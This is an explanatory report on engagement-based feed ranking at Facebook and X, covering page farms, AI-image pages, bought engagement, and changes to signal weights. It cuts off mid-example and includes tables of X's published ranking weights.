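In October 2019 Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, finished an internal study of page farms run mainly from Kosovo and Macedonia. Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) reports that the farms' pages reached 140 million people in the United States each month. Combined into a single page, they would have been the largest on Facebook by 40%. Farms ran all of the top 15 pages aimed at American Christians, 10 of the top 15 aimed at Black Americans and 4 of the top 12 aimed at Native Americans. The largest page for Black Americans, run from Kosovo, reached 30 million users a month. Evangelical Focus'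 *Eastern European trolls controlled large US Christian Facebook pages* reports that the farms' Christian pages reached about 75 million people, 20 times as many as the next largest Christian page.

Reach counts everyone who was shown a post, including people who scrolled past it. Some later accounts give a far smaller total. For example, *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (Hao, 2021) puts the same farms' American reach at nearly half a million. That can't be right if one page reached 30 million, and Hao's earlier report on the study gave 140 million.

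Allen found that 75% of the people who saw the farms' posts had never followed any of their pages. Facebook's system had put the posts into their feeds. Allen blamed the farms' reach on the platform's choices rather than its users' choices.

Ranking by engagement suits page farms. A farm can copy a post that has already done well instead of working out for itself what people like. The system predicts how users will react to the copy, and those reactions depend little on whether the page wrote it or knows anything about its audience. The farm can then publish the same post on many pages. Hao found that posting one article across several pages could as much as double the number of people who clicked on it. Facebook did too little to penalise this repetition, so in practice the platform rewarded it.

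Facebook also paid some of the farms. Its Instant Articles programme, launched in 2015, opened publishers' stories inside the Facebook app and shared the advertising revenue, of which Facebook kept 30%. Large Western publishers soon lost interest because the payments were too low, but the same payments were attractive in poorer countries. A successful operator in Myanmar could earn thousands of dollars a month, ten times the average salary. At one point as many as 60% of the web domains enrolled in Instant Articles used the spammy writing tactics of clickbait farms, according to Allen's report.

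Myanmar shows how quickly this could displace other publishers. In 2015, six of the ten websites with the most Facebook engagement there belonged to legitimate media. A year after Instant Articles became available worldwide, only two did, and by 2018 none did. The timing suggests that the payments mattered, though other things were also changing in Myanmar. The decline and the Macedonian farms both began before MSI, so the farms are evidence about engagement ranking in general. Allen's figures describe a single period, so they cannot show how much the 2018 weights added.

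When MIT Technology Review published Allen's findings in 2021, a Facebook executive objected that these were spammers after money and should not be confused with foreign influence operations. The distinction is fair as to motive, but it matters less to someone reading the posts, because farms turn to politics whenever it is profitable. In the Philippines, the company Twinmark Media switched from celebrity news to promoting Rodrigo Duterte during his 2016 presidential campaign. Former employees said they had experimented and found that posts in Duterte's favour did best, though many people assumed that politicians had hired the company.

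Facebook removed the farms' pages from its payment programmes and introduced penalties for pages that pretended to be local to another country, or that built an audience on one topic and then switched to another. But operators who lost one page started another, and Hao found that enforcement was slow. She and Allen, who had by then left Facebook, identified more than 2,000 pages run from Cambodia and Vietnam that behaved like clickbait farms, and found that such pages could stay in the programmes for hundreds of days.

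Facebook said Hao's analysis was flawed because many of the pages had never earned anything. But its spokesman also said that about half of the Cambodian pages had registered for payments at some point, more than the 35% Hao had counted. He said 30 of them were still earning.

Copying remained profitable after that. Allen's *Widely Viewed Content Report Analysis, Q2 2022* found that 17.5% of the content on Facebook's own list of its most viewed content violated the company's policies. Unoriginal material from anonymous accounts dominated the top Reels, Facebook's short videos. The list covers only a few dozen items, so it is a poor guide to the average feed, but these were the posts that benefited most from Facebook's ranking.

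### Pages of AI-generated images

A page farm that copies posts has to find a successful one first, and the original owner may complain. Image generators removed both problems, and by 2023 a page operator could produce dozens of striking pictures a day that nobody else owned.

DiResta and Goldstein studied 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. In April 2024 the pages had a median of 81,000 followers and a mean of about 147,000. Log cabins and other houses appeared on 43 pages, children on 28, wood carvings on 19 and Jesus on 13. Users saw the images hundreds of millions of times. One picture of a kitchen, from a page that had previously posted about cooking, was one of the most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions.

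The captions were often more important than the pictures. Many pages posted pictures of cakes with the caption "This is my first cake! I will be glad for your marks", and posts with that phrase collected more than a million interactions between December 2023 and March 2024. Other posts showed an elderly person or a child beside a carving, captioned as if they had made it by hand. The people were not real, but many commenters congratulated them. Such captions worked even with absurd pictures. An image of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs and captioned "Made it with my own hands!", drew 209,000 reactions and more than 4,000 comments.

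These captions exploit the central difficulty in the 2017 rule by imitating requests that Facebook meant to protect, such as someone asking friends what they think of a first cake. The cake and the baker do not exist, but a model cannot detect that from the words alone. Congo Check, a fact-checking organisation, identified one such image as comment bait, and Facebook labelled it false. By then the image had passed a million interactions, and dozens of similar images on other pages had no label.

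Facebook had also begun to recommend far more posts from accounts that users had no connection with. These rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023, so a page no longer needed followers, or followers' friends, to find an audience. A report on the same research in LAist described a possible cycle in which recommended posts gain engagement and Facebook then recommends them to more people. DiResta and Goldstein suspect that this explains much of the pages' success. After they had clicked on such images for several days, Facebook filled their own feeds with more, on subjects they had never looked up.

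Several of the older pages also switched from mostly publishing clickbait links to posting images with the link in the first comment, probably because their operators thought the ranking favoured pictures over links. The image drew engagement, and the link led to a website crowded with advertisements. Meta told the researchers that it had acted against pages engaged in inauthentic behaviour and had demoted the clickbait sites.

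DiResta and Goldstein found the pages they studied by searching for repeated captions, following links between pages and noting what Facebook recommended to them. This method can show that the practice exists and can reach a huge audience, but not how common AI images were on Facebook as a whole. It probably also missed the operators who made the most convincing images.

### Bonus payments and Meta's later rules

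Besides earning money through outside websites, posters could earn it from Facebook itself, which had an invitation-only bonus that paid creators according to how well their photos and text posts performed. In August 2024 Jason Koebler of the technology site 404 Media reported that people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines were making AI images to collect this bonus, often after taking lessons from others who had done so. Because Facebook paid them for engagement, they didn't need to draw anyone to a website, sell anything or hold a political view.

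The bonus made the incentive simpler and stronger by paying page owners directly. Under the ranking alone, a page that won a million reactions gained reach, which its owner still had to turn into money. The bonus also meant that wherever Facebook's measure of a good post was flawed, it spent money on the wrong posts. It is unclear how many AI-image pages depended on the bonus. DiResta and Goldstein did not interview operators, and many of the pages they studied were clearly earning money elsewhere.

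Meta tightened its rules in 2025, this time limiting earnings as well as reach. In April it announced that accounts using long, distracting captions, too many hashtags or captions unrelated to the picture would reach only their own followers and could not earn money from those posts. In July it announced penalties for accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's videos, photos or text without adding anything. These accounts temporarily lose access to payments, and Facebook reduces the reach of everything they share. Meta said it had taken action against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement in the first half of the year and removed about 10 million profiles that impersonated large creators.

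Cutting off pay is a sensible response to posters who are in it for the money. But the rule on copying works better against the old page farms than the new ones, because software can match a stolen video to its original but has nothing to compare with a newly generated picture of a cabin.

Even plain copying continued. DFRLab's *How social media manipulation fuels anti-Ukraine sentiment in Poland* (2025) traced a post of 23 August about the deportation of a Ukrainian man for hooliganism. It first appeared on the page of a Polish clickbait website, with a link in the comments to an inaccurate article about a real case. A few hours later, seven other pages published the same words and pictures in the same minute, which suggests automation. Those pages had 700,000 followers in total and names unrelated to politics, such as "Hug me like you've never hugged anyone before". One case can't show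 whether copying had become rarer, but identical posts in the same minute are among the easiest kinds of coordination to detect.

### Buying an audience

Posters who cannot attract engagement can buy it, and some buy or steal a whole page. DiResta and Goldstein describe a page that had belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers for months. On 29 December 2023 it changed its name to "Life Nature" and began posting AI images. Between 31 December and 6 January it gained 328,900 followers. The second post after the change received more than 32,000 likes and 17,000 comments. The band's booking agent said someone had hacked the page.

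Fifty of the 125 pages in the study had changed their names, and the old names often referred to an entirely different subject. Some pages gained followers before they had posted anything that could have attracted them. Those followers were probably fake, though the evidence is circumstantial. A large following makes a page look more credible to real users and raises its price. Hao reports signs of a black market in which clickbait operators sell pages with large audiences to buyers including political operatives.

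Likes and comments are also for sale individually. To test whether platforms catch them, NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, bought some for *Falling Behind* (2019). Its researchers paid 16 sellers, 11 of them Russian, to boost 105 posts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. For €300, they received 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers, about half a cent each on average.

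Four weeks later, about four in five of these purchases were still in place. The researchers had also identified 18,739 accounts that the sellers used, and they reported a sample of them to the platforms. Three weeks after that, more than 95% of the reported accounts were still active.

What buyers gain is less clear, because the test measured whether fake engagement remained on the posts but not whether it brought them more real viewers. On Facebook it may have brought fewer than the totals imply, because MSI gave less weight to interactions between strangers, and a bought account is a stranger to almost everyone. A few hundred early comments could still help if they persuaded real people to join in, since that later engagement would be genuine.

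## How Facebook reweighted its signals afterwards

In addition to making rules against bait and copying, Facebook changed the point values of its signals several times between 2018 and 2025, usually after its own researchers had linked a signal to something harmful. Leaked documents describe the results of some of these changes, though rarely with numbers.

### The angry reaction

In 2016 Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" emoji reactions alongside the like button. From 2017 its ranking counted each of them as five likes. Merrill and Oremus (2021) explain in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that Facebook gave emoji more weight because choosing one takes an extra step and so probably reflects a stronger feeling. One employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Zuckerberg publicly encouraged a user to press the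 angry button to show dislike, although doing so made Facebook show more posts of the same kind.

| Date | Angry reaction, in likes | "Love" and "sad", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality news, toxic posts and anti-vaccine content. According to a memo from that November, quoted by CBS News, the same was true of shares and "haha" reactions. Another memo a month later described users posting increasingly outrageous things to get comments and reactions.

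Staff had been circulating proposals to cut the angry reaction's weight since July 2019, but managers dropped a worldwide version at the last minute because they did not want to treat some emotions as worth more than others. There was a case for caution, as one employee called anger a "core human emotion" and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt regimes may depend on posts that provoke it. Research in 2020 found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. This was a problem for the MSI formula, which Facebook had designed partly to encourage people to post.

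After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for these reductions. Facebook also adjusted other signals around the same time, so the change to the angry reaction may not explain the whole effect. For example, it stopped counting comments of a single character. Until then, a comment consisting of a full stop had counted for as much as 15 likes, and posters had used such comments to push posts up the feed.

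The cut probably had so little downside because angry reactions were rare. Users gave 429 million of them a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, they would have added only about 3% to the points from likes, but they were concentrated on the posts that Facebook's researchers most wanted to reduce. Their rarity also limited what the cut could do. In the earlier example, angry reactions accounted for only 30 of the banned-book story's 344 points. Without them, the story would still have scored nearly three times as much as the baby photo because of its comments.

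In April 2019 Facebook also introduced a way to demote posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, but Merrill and Oremus found no record of how well it worked. That same year a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion. Facebook's usual penalty cut a score in half, so a post with a billion points would still rank first after being penalized.

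Some of the highest scores may have come from weights that Facebook set to promote new features. Live video could receive a weight of up to 600, which staff blamed for the very rapid spread of several low-quality videos. Facebook capped the weight at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

### Downstream MSI for civic and health posts

The weight of comments and reshares was harder to cut than that of an unpopular emoji, because MSI was meant to increase them. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed starting with "deep reshares", those that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. He argued that harmful posts often spread this way before Facebook could catch them. Staff later focused on downstream MSI, the prediction of activity further along the chain. Reducing it had slowed the spread of false content in tests, so Facebook removed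 it for civic and health posts in spring 2020.

Removing it by category requires software that can recognise the category. Facebook's staff warned in the plan for their larger experiment that the software for recognising civic posts missed many of them in the countries at highest risk of violence, so the repair was weakest there. Staff preferred changes that applied to every post, partly because these needed no judgement about individual posts and so seemed easier to defend. An employee commenting on the plan reported that demoting deep reshares had reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

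Zuckerberg was reluctant to go further. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, briefed him in April 2020 on a proposal to remove downstream MSI more widely. She wrote in a memo, which Hagey and Horwitz obtained, that he was open to testing the idea but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

That condition was hard to meet because Facebook was judging repairs to MSI by MSI itself, which counted comments and reshares regardless of their quality. A change that prevented a thousand angry comments would register as a loss of engagement even if it worked as intended. Facebook may still have had a legitimate worry, since wider removal could also have reduced the spread of harmless posts that people were glad to see. The published accounts do not give the size of either effect.

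Expecting the press coverage, Facebook argued in an internal memo that polarisation had fallen in several countries where many people use social media. That is a reasonable response to the claim that Facebook is the chief cause of polarisation, but it doesn't address the company's own test results.

### "Worth your time" and "bad for the world"

In 2019 Facebook began asking some users directly about posts, with the question "Is this post worth your time?" It can't ask everyone about every post, so it uses the answers to train a model. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) describes the method. Facebook looks for signs that tend to accompany a favourable answer. It combines these with facts about the post, such as its type, its author and the engagement it has received, to predict how worthwhile each user would find it. Facebook applied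 these predictions to links in May 2019 and to photos and videos that August. In July 2020 it added predictions of what people would not want to see, based on surveys and on actions such as hiding or reporting a post.

Gupta (2021) points out in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* that surveys have an advantage over comment counts because people mostly answer them when they are not in the middle of reacting to a post. Surveys are also harder for posters to manipulate because the platform chooses whom to ask. But few posts ever get a survey response. For the rest, Facebook relies on a prediction based partly on past engagement, so comments won by bait may still make a post look worthwhile.

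Facebook put a different question to users in 2020, asking whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that posts with high reach were more likely to be rated bad. The team trained a model to predict these ratings and ran two experiments:

- The first strongly demoted posts that the model expected users to call bad for the world. Users saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often.
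- The second demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in the feed, and neither the number of visits nor the time spent fell.

Facebook approved the second version. An internal summary described the first set of results as good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", Facebook's term for visits. Former Google employee Tristan Harris had testified that Facebook sets its teams' goals partly by the number of sessions, according to a question to the company published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2021). Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne told Roose and colleagues that the company had never changed the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may be true, but the summary shows that a drop in visits was enough to make this team look for a weaker change.

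Angry reactions were a small part of the score, so Facebook could ignore them without anyone visiting less. But the posts that people called bad for the world disproportionately had wide reach, and at least some of them seem to have been bringing people back. Whatever weights it chose, Facebook could not have removed them at full strength without losing some visits. Losing those visits was not necessarily bad for users. By the standard Zuckerberg set when he announced MSI, less time but better spent, the stronger version might have counted as a success.

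For a few weeks after the November 2020 election, Facebook gave more weight to "news ecosystem quality", its internal rating of publishers. Posts from CNN, The New York Times and NPR became more visible, and posts from the highly partisan pages Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, who oversaw this work, said the company had always meant the change to be temporary.

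Another proposal was to demote "hate bait", posts that stay within the rules but provoke a flood of hateful comments. Facebook did this only in groups. Two people familiar with the decision told Roose and colleagues that the policy team had found a wider version would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen denied a political motive and objected that opponents could cut a page's reach by filling its comments with abuse. He was right that this kind of penalty is open to gaming.

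### Less politics, then more again

In February 2021 Facebook began testing ways to show less political content, first with a small share of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia and then in the United States. Users had complained about the amount of politics in their feeds, although it made up only about 3% of what Americans saw. The log in *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), which runs to 2025, records that in August 2021 Facebook put less weight on predicted comments and shares, and more on predicted negative feedback, for political posts in the tests. Backstrom told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. In April 2020, Zuckerberg had resisted a wider removal of downstream MSI.

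People in the tests said they saw less content they did not find valuable, and Facebook applied the change worldwide in July 2022. In April 2023 it reported giving more weight to survey-based signals for political posts, including whether people found the posts informative or worth their time.

The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that Zuckerberg and the board, tired of accusations of bias, had also taken a much blunter approach in late 2021, telling staff to demote "sensitive" topics as far as possible. Views of publishers that Facebook rated as high quality fell more than views of less trusted ones. Complaints about misinformation rose, donations through Facebook's fundraisers fell, and users disliked the result. Demoting a whole topic treats a careful election report much like a hoax about the same election, which may explain why the mix of content got worse. The company retreated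 from the most aggressive option, which would have stopped all recommendations of political content. Its spokeswoman told The Washington Times (2023) that it had tested various approaches and settled on changes that reduced politics "while giving people the experiences they want".

The combined effect on news was large. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) compared 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations with posts by 21 large pages unconnected with news, such as Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League. Reactions to the news posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, far more than after the 2018 change, while reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. A general loss of interest in Facebook should have reduced both. The news organisations did not post less, and visits to a subset of their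 websites stayed fairly steady, so a collapse of interest in news is also unlikely.

Talaga and colleagues found that low-quality outlets lost the most, which seems to contradict the Journal's report. The two findings may be compatible, because the researchers counted reactions over about four years, while the Journal described views during a shorter, more drastic experiment. The researchers also used outside quality ratings, based partly on the work of fact-checkers, while the Journal's report used Facebook's own, so the two accounts may sort publishers differently. Both show that Facebook could make a category of content much less visible, but neither establishes that feeds became less hostile or that the remaining discussion improved.

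On 7 January 2025 Meta reversed course. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* (2025) says the company will treat politics more like other subjects and may recommend political posts from accounts that people don't follow, with a setting for those who want less. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that in the same announcement Meta said it had been demoting too many posts just because its systems predicted they might break the rules, and that it was getting rid of many of these demotions.

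Reactions to news rose after the reversal, especially for low-quality outlets. Talaga and colleagues have data only until 13 February 2025, and the recovery had started around the presidential election, so it is uncertain how much of it the policy caused. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, observes in *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* (2025) that the announcement left unclear whether political posts would again gain reach from predicted comments and shares, and whether Meta would also undo protections in countries such as Ethiopia. The published policy does not settle either question.

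### Facebook's ranking in 2026

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes how the company ranks posts from the friends, groups and pages a user follows. A lightweight model first cuts the available posts to about 500, which the system then scores in the usual way. Many of the predictions Meta describes concern attention rather than conversation, such as whether the user will scroll past a post, skip a video or stay on a website after clicking a link. Others estimate how strongly the user wants to interact with a particular friend or page.

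Meta also publishes a longer, undated list drawn from more than 100 prediction models, grouped by how well each one indicates that a post will be valuable to the user. The "worth your time" prediction is in the second group. The first group, which Meta tends to use most, includes a prediction of how many further comments a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it. This is similar to downstream MSI, which Facebook removed for civic and health posts in 2020, so Facebook apparently still uses the idea in its general ranking. A predicted angry reaction, once worth five likes, now reduces a post's distribution. Meta does not publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much a favourable survey prediction counts relative to a likely comment.

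A separate system recommends posts from accounts the user does not follow, and its share of the feed has kept growing. According to the software vendor PostEverywhere, Meta's figures for April to June 2026 show that recommended posts made up 36.6% of American feed views. Posts from friends made up 20.2%, eight years after Facebook rebuilt the feed around friends.

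## X's ranking formula and the weight it gave to replies

Outsiders know about Facebook's points mostly from leaked documents, but X published its own weights, first in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and again in August 2026. In both lists, a predicted reply counted for much more than a predicted like. Like Facebook, X was rewarding conversation without measuring its quality. Between the two lists, X replaced the system that makes the predictions, and in July 2026 it changed how replies counted in order to reduce rage bait.

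### The 2023 formula

On 31 March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company posted much of its recommendation code on GitHub. The release included its engagement formula, something no major platform had published before. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, considered the formula the most important part of the release.

*Awesome Twitter Algo* (Brigadir and Boykis, 2023) lists the ten actions that X's ranking formula predicted. A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet (now a repost) 1 and a reply 27. A reply that the post's author engaged with had a weight of 75. A report had a weight of −369, and a single prediction covering "show less often", mute and block had a weight of −74.

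The formula included some protection against bait. Opening the conversation under a post counted only if the user then liked or replied to something there, or stayed for at least two minutes. Brigadir and Boykis suggest that the two-minute rule guards against posts that lure people into the comments and then disappoint them, much as Facebook demoted links that readers soon abandoned. Replies had no such check, so a furious reply had the same weight as a friendly one unless the user also muted, blocked or reported someone.

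Jeff Allen, who had studied page farms at Facebook, found the formula in one of the documentation files. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, quotes him as saying that replies were the most important signal and that the formula closely resembled Facebook's MSI. But Facebook cut the points for interactions between strangers by 70%, while Twitter's nearest equivalent was a 25% discount on posts from accounts the user did not follow.

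Twitter soon replaced the list. Its engineers said the first weights were left over from when Jack Dorsey ran the company, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The new list halved the weight of a reply to 13.5 and lowered one of the click weights from 11 to 10. The other weights stayed the same, so if the first list was Dorsey's formula, Twitter under Musk kept nearly all of it.

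The number 27 is somewhat confusing because it was a reply's weight in the first list, while in the second a reply weighed 27 times as much as a like (13.5 ÷ 0.5). After Twitter became X, the company again gave 75 and 13.5 as its current reply weights, according to WeRSM's *X Shares Insights Into Key Factors That Dictate Post Reach*.

The code also quadrupled the scores of posts from subscribers to Twitter Blue, a paid service, for users who followed them and doubled the scores for other users. Narayanan warns against reading this as two to four times the reach, since how far a higher score moves a post depends on the posts it is competing with.

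The release left out the trained models, the data and much of the code that detects rule-breaking. Messing argued that understanding the ranking would require auditing the feeds it produced, but Twitter had just raised the price of the necessary data to about $500,000 a year. One critic quoted by Fortune (2023) called the release "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". That seems too harsh, because the weights alone showed what the company was rewarding, though not why a particular post appeared in a particular feed.

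### A new model, but still a weighted sum

Musk promised regular updates in 2023. Social Media Today complains that they never came, though X released newer code in 2025. On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish the full code within seven days and then every four weeks. PPC Land (2026) dates the release to 20 January. The new system came from xAI, Musk's AI company, and uses the same kind of model as its chatbot, Grok.

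X said in its documentation that it had removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics (rules of thumb that engineers write by hand). But when X published a further release in May, Machine Learning At Scale found the old weighted sum still in the code, with 22 actions in it. The new model had changed how X estimates the chance of a reply, but engineers still set the weight given to that chance.

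The numbers themselves arrived on 13 August 2026. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger and included the parameters that weight each signal. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said people could run parts of the ranking system themselves. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) copies out the main weights from xAI's repository:

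| Predicted action | First list, 31 March 2023 | Revised list, 2023 | 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 27 | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 75 | not listed |
| Quote | not listed | not listed | 5 |
| Share by direct message | not listed | not listed | 5 |
| Follow the author | not listed | not listed | 4 |
| Copy the post's link | not listed | not listed | 20 |
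| "Not interested" | −74 (with mute and block) | −74 (with mute and block) | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | see above | see above | −58.8 |
| Block the author | see above | see above | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −369 | −234 |

Likes and reposts have the same weights in all three lists, but the weight of a reply fell from 54 times that of a like to 27 times and then to 10 times. Negative feedback also lost weight, but proportionally less. "Not interested" weighed 2.7 times as much as a reply in the first list, 5.5 times in the revised list, and 8.6 times in August 2026. Going by these weights, X had become less likely to show people a post that they might reply to but might also reject.

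X's ranking formula now gives its largest positive weight to copying a post's link, presumably to send it to someone outside X. This may be a better proxy for value than a reply, since people often forward posts they think a friend would like. But they also forward posts to laugh at them, and the formula gives both the same weight.

Some of the old heuristics also survived. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, describes a 25% discount on posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It also describes a rule that cuts an author's second post in a batch to 62.5% of its score, the third to about 44%, and later posts further, with a floor of 25%. Both rules appear with the same numbers in Brigadir and Boykis's notes on the 2023 code.

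Nobody outside X can confirm that the live app uses these values on any given day, and X can change them without notice. The August list is good evidence of the formula X used around that date, but weaker evidence for any other month.

### Why a report weighs 468 times as much as a like

After the August release, many people wrongly repeated that one report cancels out 468 likes. The figure comes from dividing the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to the likes and reports a post has already received.

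Some actions are far more likely than others, and the weights have to make up for this. Suppose a typical post has a 2% chance of getting a like from a given viewer and a 1 in 25,000 chance of getting a report. The like adds 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the score. If a report had a weight of −0.5, it would subtract only 0.00002, and even a post ten times as likely to be reported would keep its place in the feed. With a weight of −234, it subtracts about 0.009, nearly as much as the like adds.

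According to Twitter's 2023 documentation, quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, engineers first chose weights that would make each action contribute about equally on average. They then adjusted the weights from time to time to improve "platform metrics". A comment in the August 2026 code also says that the weights partly reflect how often people take each action. If the weights depended only on frequency, the ratio of 468 would just mean that likes are 468 times as common as reports.

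This makes individual weights hard to interpret. The August list penalises a block less than a mute, even though blocking is more drastic. One possible reason is that X's users block more often than they mute, so each predicted block needs less amplification. The fall in the reply weight since 2023 could mean that X values replies less, or that the new model assigns them higher probabilities. These two explanations can't be distinguished without the average probabilities, which X has not published alongside the weights.

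Past actions still affect ranking indirectly. Social Media Today tells brands that a viewer's report or block affects only what that viewer sees. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is more cautious and seems closer to the truth, since reports could also influence how the model is trained, or moderation systems outside the formula. Messing notes that in the 2023 system, live data on responses to a tweet came to dominate the predictions as it accumulated. The formula did not count a thousand angry replies directly, but they could greatly raise the predicted chance that the next viewer would reply too.

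### How a post that people dislike can win

Suppose X is ranking two posts for the same user, using its weights of 13 August 2026. Post A is a pleasant photograph, and post B mocks people who live in the user's city.

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0250 | 0.02 | 0.0100 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.0500 | 0.04 | 0.2000 |
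| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | −0.0432 | 0.003 | −0.1296 |
| Score | | | 0.0318 | | 0.0804 |

The user is less likely to like the jibe (post B) than the photograph, and three times as likely to press "not interested" on it. Even after the penalty for negative feedback removes well over half of its points, the jibe scores two and a half times as much as the photograph, because the user is four times as likely to reply to it.

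For the two posts to tie, the chance that the user presses "not interested" on the jibe would have to rise from 0.003 to about 0.0041. Under the revised 2023 weights, it would have had to reach about 0.0063, so a smaller increase is enough under the August formula. Reports have a much stronger effect. A 1 in 2,000 chance that the user reports post B would subtract 0.117 and push its score below zero. X squeezes negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, and posts in that band rank below all others.

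The formula is therefore fairly good at holding down posts that people would report, but much worse at holding down posts that merely annoy them. Plenty of rage bait breaks no rules, so few people think to report it. Someone annoyed enough to reply has also already vented, and may never open the menu that contains "not interested".

### Whose values the feed amplified

Real feeds might contain few posts like the jibe. The most direct evidence so far is Epstein and colleagues' study of users' values. It appeared in August 2026, but its feeds date from September and October 2024, so they reflect neither the Grok-based system nor the August weights.

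The participants, all in the United States, installed a browser extension that recorded their "For You" feed, which X ranks, and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they had chosen. A language model scored each post for 19 basic values, such as tradition, security, caring and concern for nature. The researchers then looked at which posts X had promoted from followed accounts into "For You", and whether the values in those posts matched the participant's own survey answers.

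They measured the match with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order):

| Compared with a participant's own values | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 |
| Values the ranking amplified, all participants | −0.15 |
| Values the ranking amplified, Democrats | −0.23 |
| Values the ranking amplified, Republicans | −0.04 |

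People had chosen accounts that broadly suited them, but the ranking favoured the posts from those accounts that suited them less. It moved up posts that expressed security, tradition and conformity to rules, and moved down posts that expressed caring or dependability. When the researchers repeated the study, Democrats again had a clear mismatch (−0.20), but Republicans had a slight match (0.04). The finding is therefore solid for Democrats, while the ranking seems to have been close to neutral for Republicans.

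Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies create a feedback loop in which Democrats argue with posts they object to, X shows them more such posts because they replied, and they argue again. Replies made up only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies the researchers recorded, but X weighted them far more heavily than likes. Participants mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats.

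Stanford HAI's summary, that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, is broader than the finding, which applied only to replies. Likes and reposts were the great majority of actions, and they went to posts users agreed with.

The evidence on replies is also limited. Of the 961 actions the researchers recorded from 149 people, 6.8%, or about 65, were replies, which is very few for comparing two parties across 19 values.

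The study measured the size of the mismatch in a way nobody had before. Because it is observational, meaning the researchers recorded what X did without changing anything, it cannot show that the weight on replies caused the mismatch. Posts about security and tradition may also have come from larger accounts or paying subscribers, and X may have promoted them for those reasons.

The paper also contains another explanation. Posts popular across the platform expressed values closer to those of Republicans. If X's model favors posts that are popular overall, Democrats would see more posts that clash with their values even if they never replied to anything. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein offers both explanations and declines to choose between them.

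Only X could test the reply explanation, by running a randomised experiment with a lower reply weight. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment comparing X's ranked and chronological feeds, but this tests the whole ranking, not the reply weight alone.

### The July 2026 boost for friends

X seems to have reached the same conclusion from its own data. After 404 Media reported on the study, Nikita Bier, until recently X's head of product, replied that the ranking had once favoured replies but no longer did. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing rage bait, and that X had known angry replies were bringing people more of it. So in July 2026 the company gave the reply prediction "a 15x boost" for posts by friends. According to Bier, this cut rage bait to roughly a tenth of its previous level.

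The change is a little different in the published code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that when two users follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for their original posts (but not their replies or reposts), raising it from 5 to 20. That is a fourfold increase rather than a fifteenfold one. Bier may have been speaking loosely, or X may have changed the setting between July and 13 August.

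The two posts from the earlier example show why a boost for friends could reduce rage bait even though it takes nothing away from an inflammatory post. Suppose a friend posted the photograph and a stranger posted the jibe, so that the jibe's score falls by 25% to 0.0603:

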